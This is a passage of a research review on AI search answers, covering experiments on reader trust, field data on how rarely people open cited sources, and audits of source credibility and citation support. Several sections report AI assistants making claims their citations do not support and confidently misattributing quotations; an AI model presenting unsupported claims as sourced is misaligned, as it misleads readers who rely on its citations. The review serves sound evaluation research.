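The closest test of replacing pages with AI text comes from research on fact-checking by paid online workers. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) used 120 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated on a six-level scale from "Pants On Fire" to "True". They collected at least ten web pages for each statement through Bing. Two groups of 100 American workers then rated the statements. Both groups saw a list of page titles and snippets, as in a search engine. Clicking a result opened the full web page for one group, while the other group got a bulleted summary of the page written by Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta.

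The summaries did not measurably reduce accuracy. Individual workers chose the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time whether they had pages or summaries, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The average error was 1.27 levels with pages and 1.30 with summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.17 levels worse with summaries to 0.11 levels better, so a large loss of accuracy is unlikely. Workers with summaries also agreed with one another more and could make about 15% more judgements in the same time.

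Results were just as close for the most blatant falsehoods, labelled "Pants On Fire". Workers identified these correctly in 24 of 100 judgements with pages and 26 of 100 with summaries. Nearly all the other judgements rated the statements as truer than they were. Accuracy with pages was already so low that summaries had little room to reduce it.

This counts against the worry, because the summaries removed the original pages' layout, adverts and footers, and the workers did as well without them. If Fogg is right that people rely heavily on design, either the design was not helping the workers here or they found other cues that worked just as well.

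The experiment still left some important cues in place. Workers chose what to open from a list of titles and snippets, so they could exercise click restraint. Each summary covered one page, and the model was prompted to begin by describing what the document was. A summary of the Drowsewell article might therefore have begun by identifying it as a post from a company's blog, whereas an AI answer that merges five pages gives no such introduction.

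The researchers also did not vary the reliability of the pages. If Bing returned mostly sound pages, workers had few bad ones to reject, and losing the cues could hardly hurt them. Workers opened more than one link in only about one judgement in seven, which is another reason to doubt that they were comparing sources closely. The result is good evidence that a summary of a known page can be as useful as the page, but much weaker evidence about a synthesis of unknown pages.

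### An answer placed above the links

Before AI Overviews, Google used featured snippets, which are answers taken from web pages and shown in a box at the top of the results, with the page's address and title underneath. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) tested them on 96 people in the UK. Participants answered four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, before and after looking at a page of results. They could not open the links.

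| What was at the top of the page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| A snippet with the correct answer | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| A snippet with a wrong answer | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| A snippet that contradicted the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% |

A single wrong snippet roughly halved the share of correct answers, even with nine other results below it. The published test statistics are consistent with counting each participant ten times, once for each result on the page. If each participant is counted once, the changes with a correct snippet and with a wrong snippet are still statistically significant, but the other two changes are not. The same arithmetic implies that 33 of the 60 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after seeing the wrong snippet, while 4 people switched to the right answer.

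People also became more confident regardless of whether the snippet was correct. On an 11-point scale, they rated wrong snippets as more credible (8.5 on average) than correct ones (6.8). Each question had only one correct and one wrong snippet, so this odd result may come from the wording of a few texts.

These readers could all see the source. Its address was small and came after the answer, much as it does on a source card, and seeing it did not protect most of them. They rated pages from organisations such as Britain's National Health Service as highly credible and gave pages from sites such as eBay low ratings. Bink and colleagues report average scores of 7.7 for credible sources and 5.0 for non-credible ones, but they sorted the sources by those same ratings, so the size of the gap means little. The ratings were also a poor guide to whether a page was correct, matching the medical evidence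 slightly less than half the time even with the "unsure" ratings left out.

AI summaries at the top of a page can also change opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either the benefits or the harms.

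Compared with no summary, the version that stressed benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable, and the version that stressed harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average attitudes of the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation. The harm summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. Summaries at the top changed attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle, but their effect on intentions and policy views was not clearly larger.

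A change of attitude is not necessarily a mistake, because a fair list of harms gives readers more to go on than they would have without a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues did not compare the AI summary with the same words from a named website, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the AI label, the prominent position or the content. Their experiment does show that people take the summary into account. Together with the medical experiment, it suggests that r′, the chance of rejecting an unreliable claim in an AI answer, could be low when the answer is wrong and the reader has no firm view.

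### Adding citations to the same answer

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how the presentation of an AI answer affects trust. In spring 2024, each of 4,927 American adults read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, which came from Google's AI search feature. One group saw it as a plain AI answer, without references. A second group saw it in the style of a featured snippet and was told that AI had not created it. The other groups each saw the AI answer with one feature added.

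Participants rated how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score, from 1 to 7, was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also said whether they would share the answer with a friend.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.043 (p = 0.27) | +0.141 (p = 0.02) |
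| References with links | +0.091 (p = 0.03) | +0.121 (p = 0.04) |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (p = 0.77) | +0.011 (p = 0.85) |
| Colours marking how certain passages are | −0.157 (p < 0.01) | −0.179 (p < 0.01) |
| Share of users who found it helpful | +0.018 (p = 0.64) | +0.022 (p = 0.68) |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but their evidence is weak. The gap is 0.043 points, equivalent to one person in 23 raising their rating by one point. It looks statistically significant in the main analysis, which treats the 44,343 ratings as separate observations although each person gave nine. The p-values in the table come from a stricter test, in which the researchers repeatedly shuffled people between groups to see how often chance produced a gap that large. Under that test, the difference in willingness to share is statistically significant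 but the difference in trust is not.

The comparison also tests only the effect of the AI label. The "ordinary search" group did not see a list of links to compare, and neither group had references, so both lacked nearly all the source cues. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people reject more bad claims when they read web pages.

References raised trust by 0.091 points, equivalent to one person in 11 moving up a point. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, the researchers replaced one link in seven of the nine answers. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the references group saw three of the altered answers. Trust in these was 0.021 points lower, not a significant difference, and willingness to share hardly changed.

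The other links in each altered answer still worked, so the result is narrower than the common interpretation that fake references work as well as real ones. A broken link also looks the same as a good one until someone clicks on it. The researchers counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions, so the data do not show how many people opened a reference. People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each question. But those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer less, even though they had looked at it longer than at any later one.

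Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, went further by giving some participants only irrelevant links. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate how much they trusted each answer. Participants saw no citations, one or five, depending on their group. Some got links from a Google search for pages that matched the answer, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and readers had to hover over one to see its address.

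Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust in answers, and that one citation raised it as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than matching ones. Readers checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, but 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Someone who found an absurd link may have trusted later answers less. That could explain why random links lowered trust relative to matching ones here, while one bad link among several did not lower it in the study by Li and Aral.

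The effect of citations on trust also depends on the kind of question. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose which of two AI responses they found more trustworthy. Showing the source increased trust for factual and technical questions, but participants largely ignored it when the question was subjective. Some also ignored explanations on topics they felt they already understood.

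A random link is irrelevant rather than unreliable. A page about car tyres gives readers no reason to think that the claim about sleep came from someone with a product to sell. A direct test would show everyone the same sentence about herbal extracts but cite a hospital for some readers and Drowsewell for others. Any difference in belief would come from the cited source. Dias and colleagues compared named and unnamed publishers for real headlines, but it is hard to find a published experiment that keeps an AI answer fixed and varies the reliability of its source. Without one, the size of r′ when readers can see a link to a bad source is largely a guess.

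### What trust ratings leave out

Higher trust helps readers only when the answer is reliable, so a rise in average trust doesn't show whether citations helped them. Suppose that 8 of 10 answers are reliable and that citations raise average trust by 0.1 points. Trust might have risen by 0.125 points for each reliable answer and not at all for the others, which would mean that readers had become better at telling them apart. The same average would result if trust had risen only for the two unreliable answers, by 0.5 points each, which would mean that readers had become worse at it.

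Comparing good and bad links doesn't solve this problem. Li and Aral changed the links but not the text, so a person who kept trusting an accurate answer with a broken reference had missed a fault in the evidence, which matters, but had not come to believe anything false.

Ratings may also differ from behaviour. Someone can rate an answer 5 out of 7 and still ask a pharmacist before buying the capsules, while someone who rates it 4 orders a three-month supply. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating citation checking as a sign of distrust, and people did give lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. But we can't tell from this correlation whether doubt led them to check or what they found caused the doubt.

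Trust ratings are more informative when the researchers know that an answer is wrong. Two of the answers in Li and Aral's experiment contained errors from the start. The answer on fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer on vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. References significantly increased trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer.

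## Field studies of whether people open the cited sources

A source cue behind a link helps only readers who open the link. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations for about one answer in ten, but they knew researchers were watching. Records of everyday browsing suggest that people open the sources of AI Overviews even less often.

### Pew's browsing records

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits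 to pages without an Overview.

The true share may be somewhat higher than 1%. The researchers had no copy of what each person saw, so they reran the searches in April and recorded the results. Some pages that had an Overview in April may not have had one in March, in which case people had no citations to click. The researchers also looked for clicks on only the first three cited sources. However, one rule in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* pushed the figure up by counting a click towards the Overview if the page appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results.

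Google rejected the study, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The choice of searches matters for the comparison between 8% and 15% because Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less after those searches even without an Overview. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for these features and for differences between people, but they accept that their data can't show that Overviews caused it.

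### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of Overviews by hiding them from some people. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All participants used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, scrolling and clicks for two weeks.

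The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. It removed every AI Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behaviour because they noticed the Overviews were gone.

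| Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, when Google offered no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first two rows come from a June revision of the paper, as PPC Land reports it, and the rest from the April draft. All figures exclude clicks on adverts. In the revision, Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, so the effect across all searches was smaller. In the April draft, people who saw Overviews clicked about a fifth less overall.

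The last row is a check on the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, and the two groups clicked about equally often. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, the difference reversed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. People who lost their Overviews began to click more, and people who gained them clicked less. Both results are hard to explain unless the Overviews themselves reduced clicks.

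The evidence on position is weaker because Google chose where each Overview appeared, and those lower on the page may have answered different kinds of questions. The effect was clearest for informational queries, which made up 71% of searches. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change when people were looking for a particular site or trying to buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches.

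After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on each question. Agarwal, interviewed in Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, said that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by the time of the survey. The survey did not test what participants had learned, so it cannot show whether Overviews left them better or worse informed.

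The sample was not typical of everyone who uses Google, because it included no phone searches and only people willing to install a tracker for money. In the plan they registered in advance, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen intended to recruit about 1,500 people, but the final sample was 1,065. The effect on clicks was large enough to detect anyway, so the smaller sample mainly weakens the findings of no difference.

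### How often people open a citation

Most clicks in the experiment went to the ordinary results below the Overview. Agarwal and Sen report that citations in Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, puts the share at about 7% and specifies that it covers searches with an Overview. At 0.37 clicks per search, either percentage gives about 3 citation clicks per 100 searches. That is higher than Pew's 1%, but the studies counted clicks differently. Agarwal and Sen recorded the pages people actually saw and could count several clicks on one page, while the Pew researchers looked only at what each person did next.

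The other 34 or so clicks per 100 searches were on ordinary search results. Readers who want more than the Overview can therefore still use the familiar cues to choose a page, but that page may not be the source of the claim they read.

Figures for phones are scarce. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a user-experience study in which the click rate for links inside Overviews was 19% on phones and 7.4% on desktops. The study's desktop rate is more than double the field experiment's, so its phone rate may also overstate how often people click in everyday searches. Chapekis and colleagues note that an Overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

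ChatGPT doesn't list ordinary search results below its answer. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visits from it to an outside website.

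The 5.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often ChatGPT sends people to websites, but many of those sessions had no sources to open, so it is a poor guide to how often people check sources. People also use ChatGPT to write emails or fix code, and the records do not show which answers drew on the web. If a quarter of the sessions had used web search (an invented figure) and all the visits came from them, people would have opened a link in about 22% of those sessions. A session can also contain many questions, which makes a visit more likely than after a single query. On the other hand, the researchers missed visits when the browser did not record where the reader had come from.

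The Google data are good enough to revise the earlier example of the shop button on the Drowsewell page, which assumed that 6 in 100 readers open the citation. If only 3 in 100 readers open any citation, and the answer has three equally attractive links, then 1 in 100 opens Drowsewell's. With the other assumptions unchanged, the button's average effect on trust falls from 0.12 points to 0.02.

Click rates also limit r′, the reader's chance of rejecting an unreliable claim in an AI answer. If readers open a cited page after about 3 in 100 searches, cues found only on that page can lead them to reject at most about 3 in 100 claims. To reject more, they must use the answer itself, what they already know or what they find elsewhere.

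### Google's reply on click quality

Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, responded to publishers' complaints about lost traffic in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She said that people were happier with the new search and were using it more than ever. Google described total clicks to websites as "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid has also said that Overviews mainly reduce "bounce clicks", where people open a page and quickly leave, but according to Search Engine Journal she has released no data to support this.

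Reid's post came out before the experiment, and its claim about total clicks does not directly contradict the results, because total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall if people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People with Overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of Overviews runs from about 12 fewer searches to about 22 more. Total clicks per person are more informative. For the kinds of query that produce an Overview, people made about 16 clicks over the two weeks with Overviews and 23.5 without, so any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

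For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested the claim that Overviews mostly prevent worthless visits. If that were true, the extra visits in the group without Overviews should have been shorter and should have ended more often with a return to Google. They found no significant difference in either respect. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity, and about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. The total time people spent on the websites was also similar.

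Hiding the Overviews added about 25 clicks per 100 searches. If 18% of those clicks were bounces (very short visits), that is roughly 4 or 5 bounces and 20 longer visits. Google may have better data, but these figures do not fit the idea that Overviews mainly remove bounces.

A bounce can also be a good decision, as it was when Checker C left the College of Pediatricians' page after eight seconds. Someone who opens the Drowsewell article, sees the shop button and goes straight back to Google has rejected a bad source. Google's measure would count that as a low-quality click, though it may be one of the most useful clicks for judging sources. The records don't show whether a reader left for this reason or because the page was slow or irrelevant.

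### AI Mode

In August 2026, Wang, Gleason and colleagues released a second field experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. They registered their plan in advance and followed 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that using only AI Mode reduced the share of searches that led to an outside website by 18.8 percentage points, while removing both AI Mode and AI Overviews raised it by 8.8 points. Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that the AI Mode period lasted one week.

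The 8.8 points are close to the result of the first experiment. In the April draft, hiding Overviews raised the share of all searches that led to a click from 40% to 50%. The two estimates for AI Mode differ more. Agarwal and Sen found a fall of only 10 points, but they counted a whole conversation as one search, which gave people more chances to click. Many people in their AI Mode group also removed the extension or installed another one to get ordinary results back, and those who stayed may not have been typical. The researchers therefore treat their AI Mode results as exploratory.

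In the study by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, participants had less trust in the information they found on Google after using AI Mode, so greater trust does not explain why they clicked less. They were also less satisfied and felt less in control. Some complained that AI Mode offered fewer or less varied sources and made particular websites hard to reach. Participants' use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points.

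These participants had not chosen AI Mode, and irritation at losing ordinary search may have affected their ratings. Trusting Google less in general is also different from doubting a particular answer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low click rate as a measure of trust. People may leave citations unopened because the interface makes them awkward to open, or because they have gone to look elsewhere.

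### News brands before AI answers

People who open a page do not always notice who published it. For *News brand attribution in distributed environments* (2019), Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen tracked the news that people in Britain read online and then asked them where particular stories came from. People named the right outlet 81% of the time when they had gone to it directly, 47% when they had come from social media and 37% when they had come from a search engine.

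These readers had been on the publisher's own page, with its name and logo in view. Many readers were therefore already forgetting the source before AI answers put these cues behind a link. The comparison probably overstates how much the route to a story affects whether readers remember the source, since someone who goes straight to the BBC's website already has the name in mind. People may also use a name to judge a story and forget it an hour later. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that every click lost to an AI Overview would have involved a careful look at the source.

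### What a missing click can mean

A browsing record shows whether someone opened a cited source, but not what they made of the claim. Suppose three people read in an AI Overview that some herbal extracts help people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner, and none of them clicks the source. The first believes the claim and plans to buy some capsules. The second only wanted to know whether such extracts exist, and now has the answer. The third sees Drowsewell's domain beside the sentence, assumes it is a shop and ignores the claim.

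Someone who leaves a search results page without clicking may have failed to find what they wanted, or may have found it on the page itself, which the industry calls good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a measure that learns from complete search sessions reviewed by people and can partly distinguish successful abandoned searches from failed ones. Such a measure could estimate how many people left satisfied, but it would need a separate check on accuracy, since people can be satisfied with a false answer.

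When Agarwal and Sen hid the Overviews, people asking the same kinds of question clicked far more, so the Overviews themselves must have reduced clicks. The difference can't be explained by Overviews appearing on questions for which nobody needs a website. However, the published breakdown does not separate "informational" queries about facts like the capital of Peru from those about matters like the safety of a sleeping pill. If most of the lost clicks came from questions like the one about Peru, little harm would follow.

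Readers also probably do not reject many Overviews because of the domains they see. A reader who rejected an answer and still wanted one would probably try the results underneath, but clicks on those results fell from about 62 to 34 per 100 searches when an Overview appeared. In Pew's data, people also closed the browser after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one. Some may have rejected the answer and given up, or searched for the publisher's name as Checker C did, but most seem to have accepted what they read.

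Click records can't show whether readers were right to accept an answer without opening its sources. Some may have seen a hospital's name beside the answer and reasonably stopped there, while others may have trusted Google without looking at the sources. The extension recorded clicks and scrolling, but not whether anyone read a domain name. To tell misplaced trust from sensible judgement, researchers would also have to check whether each answer was correct and ask readers, soon after the search, what they believed and whose website it came from.

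## Audits of which sites assistants cite and whether those sites support the answer

To find out whether AI answers deserve readers' trust, researchers send a large set of queries to a live assistant, save the answers and examine the pages they cite. These audits involve no readers, so they provide no evidence about r or r′. They provide only indirect evidence about s′, the share of unreliable claims in AI answers, because the audits in this section measure how reputable the cited sites are and whether the cited pages support the text, not whether the text is true.

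### How an audit works

The sample of queries affects the result. Xu and colleagues used topics that were trending on Google, so 51% of their queries were about sport and only 0.5% about health. Their software typed each query into a fresh browser with no search history, expanded the AI Overview if there was one, and saved its text and links along with the ordinary results on the page.

The same query can bring up different sources each time it is run. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each of 100 queries twice, at the same time and from the same place and type of device. On average, 66% of the pages cited in either of the two AI Overviews appeared in both. The figure was 78% for Google's ordinary results and 46% for Gemini, Google's chatbot. An audit can therefore estimate how often something happens across thousands of queries, but can't show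 what a particular reader saw.

Researchers judge the sources by looking up each cited domain in a list of reliability ratings, which outside raters give to whole websites or publishers. Several audits use Media Bias/Fact Check. Its rating for factual reporting weights failed fact checks at 40%, sourcing quality at 25%, transparency at 25% and one-sidedness at 10%. Xu and colleagues mainly used PC1, which merges several sets of expert and crowd ratings into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

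Researchers usually have a language model split each answer into short factual claims and check whether the cited pages support each one. People then review a sample of the model's judgments.

A rating for a whole site doesn't capture differences between its pages. A Facebook link may lead to a hospital's announcement or to a stranger's opinion, but both normally receive the same rating of 0.407. A rating based on political news is also a weak guide to how well the same outlet covers medicine. Dias and colleagues checked headlines and found that distrusted sites also publish many true stories.

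Missing ratings are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues found that PC1 covered 60% of the AI Overview citations they collected, and that most of the unrated links led to social platforms and brand-owned sites. Media Bias/Fact Check usually covers about a fifth of cited domains. Drowsewell's site would almost certainly be unrated, so an assistant could cite dozens of shops like it without changing the assistant's average score. Audits of source quality mostly leave out such sites, and readers of AI answers no longer see the shop button on them.

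### Conflicting findings on source quality

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page, with mean PC1 credibility scores of 0.732 and 0.611. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear elsewhere on the first page. These scored slightly higher on average (0.757) than the cited sites that did (0.724).

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found the opposite in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran 11,372 English queries, mostly from older research collections, in seven countries in late 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025. AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary search results listed. Both differences were statistically significant, but with 2.8 million sets of results, even a very small difference would be.

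Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found no overall advantage for AI search. They sent 55,936 queries to six assistants and to Google and Bing. On a credibility scale from −10 to 10, Bing averaged 4.38 and Google 2.54. Google's AI Mode (3.23), Grok (3.17), Perplexity (2.95) and Copilot (2.79) scored between the two, and ChatGPT (2.48) and Gemini (2.16) scored just below Google.

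Grossman and colleagues checked source credibility for one kind of question, which asked what a named American politician is known for. Sites with a medium or low credibility rating made up 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews, 15.0% in Gemini and 10.6% in ordinary Google results.

| Audit | Queries | Period | AI systems | Rating and share of AI sources covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
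| Aral and colleagues | 11,372, mostly from research collections | Oct 2024 to Nov 2025 | AI Overviews | Media Bias/Fact Check, 19% | worse than ordinary results |
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 trending terms, related questions and controversial questions | trends from Jul and Aug 2025 | six assistants, not AI Overviews | Media Bias/Fact Check, 16% to 29% | mostly between Google and Bing |
| Grossman and colleagues | questions about politicians | Dec 2025 | AI Overviews and Gemini | Media Bias/Fact Check, about half | slightly worse (Overviews) or worse (Gemini) |
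| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | Mar and Apr 2026 | AI Overviews | PC1, 60% | better than the whole first page |

A closer look at the results from Zhang and colleagues resolves part of the conflict. Four of the six assistants scored higher than Google, and the assistants had no overall advantage mainly because of Bing's high score. Much of that score came from Bing's own bing.com pages, which made up 28% of its citations, and from cambridge.org, which made up 9%. Wikipedia, which scored only −0.9, lowered the scores of engines that cited it. It accounted for 32% of all citations in the comparison and 41% of Gemini's. If Gemini's 41% refers to rated citations, the rest of its sources averaged about 4.3, close to Bing's total. The ranking of the engines therefore depends heavily on Wikipedia's low rating, which is debatable. The professional fact checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew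 observed often, and rightly, went to Wikipedia early.

Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier audits went wrong by using broad categories, which can't separate a careful news organisation from a merely adequate one. But when they repeated their own analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality scores, the Overviews' sources still scored much higher, so the choice of rater alone can't explain why Aral and colleagues found the reverse.

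How researchers group the ratings may matter more. Aral and colleagues counted medium-credibility sites as low-credibility. Grossman and colleagues reported the two levels separately and found that 11.4% of AI Overview sources had questionable ratings, but only 0.5% of all AI Overview sources were rated low, compared with 0.2% for ordinary results. If the data from Aral and colleagues look similar, their "low-credibility" group consists almost entirely of medium-credibility sites.

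### Which search results to compare with

The difference between the two studies' findings probably has more to do with which ordinary results they counted than with how they rated sites. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search. Half of these led to social media, video or question-and-answer sites such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the Overviews' sources. Grossman and colleagues counted only about nine ordinary results per search.

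Xu and colleagues also compared the Overviews with just the top of the page:

| Ordinary results included | Average score of AI Overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overviews' sources are slightly worse than the first three links, and clearly better only when the comparison includes links far down the page. In a comparison with about nine links, the two would be roughly equal, so small differences in the queries or ratings could determine which scored higher. That would explain why Xu and colleagues' results differ from those of the two audits that found AI Overviews a little worse than ordinary search.

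Another check suggests that Overviews score higher mainly because they avoid social media. When Xu and colleagues kept only the sites that also appeared in one of two other rating sets, the difference in PC1 scores shrank to 0.008 with one set and 0.005 with the other. One of the sets covers only news sites. Among established news sites, Overviews do not seem to choose noticeably better sources than Google's ranking does.

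Dates and topics may explain some of the remaining differences. Google could have improved how it selects sources between 2024 and 2026, and a question from an old research collection needs different sources than a question about last night's basketball score. No one has run the same queries and rated the results the same way over that period, so the size of these effects is unknown.

The top results are the more relevant comparison for readers because, as Schultheiß and colleagues found, most first clicks go to the top link. Someone who used to open that link and now reads an AI Overview gets information from sites that are, on average, about as reputable or slightly less so. In the earlier example, an assistant had to cut unreliable claims by a third to break even. These ratings can't be used directly in that formula because they assess sites rather than individual claims, but they provide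 no evidence that AI Overviews improve on the top results by close to a third.

Assistants also differ in how credible their sources are. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. An average for "AI search" therefore doesn't describe any particular product, and an audit of GPT-4o is a poor guide to the models that have since replaced it.

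Averages of source quality also leave out answers with no sources, even though these answers give readers no publisher to judge. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews showed references in 92% of answers to ordinary queries but only 50% of answers to Covid queries, although the sample had just 74 Covid queries.

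### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A good source helps only if the answer reports it correctly. Citation support means that the cited page contains the claim it is cited for. To measure it, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
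|---|---|---|
| Clear | a cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | the pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | the cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | a cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | no cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three verdicts make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. One Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader could discover this error by opening the page. Another Overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, which may well be true, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.

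Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support for the claim. A larger weakness is that the measurement could also understate support, because Xu and colleagues could not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. A claim that came from a cited video could therefore count as omitted. If the missing pages supported every claim they could have, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

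Live information also inflates the figure. Fewer than half of the claims about climate topics had support, mainly because these queries were often about the weather, and the forecast pages had changed by the time the software visited them. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, which is encouraging but based on only 74 Overviews.

The median Overview had support for 93% of its claims, and 42% of Overviews had support for every claim. If each of the 13 claims in an average-length Overview independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of such Overviews would have support for every claim, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same Overviews. About 3% of Overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, and readers could not identify these by their appearance.

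### Why the estimates of support differ so much

Other audits have found error rates far above 11%, partly because their tests are stricter. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against all the pages that an Overview cited, so a claim passed if any of those pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a page that didn't.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks individual citations by breaking an answer into statements and building two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Comparing the grids reveals citations that point to the wrong page. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems tested, which included "deep research" tools that search at length and write long reports. These tools were less overconfident than ordinary AI search and could cite sources very thoroughly, but many of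 their statements still lacked support from the listed sources.

According to Grossman and colleagues, Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit, found that 25% of citations did not support their sentence. In 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether ChatGPT's search could trace 200 quotations to their source. ChatGPT gave confident but wrong answers in 146 cases, according to Aral and colleagues. A 2025 follow-up found that eight AI search tools cited the wrong news source about 60% of the time, and that Grok's error rate was 94%.

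The Tow Center tested whether assistants could trace a quotation to its publisher, a narrow task that an assistant can fail even when it answers ordinary questions well, so the results do not show that most citations in everyday answers are wrong. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of answers to medical questions, in which roughly 30% of a leading system's claims were not supported by its sources and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. All these tests used older models, so they are better evidence of how assistants fail than of how often they fail now.

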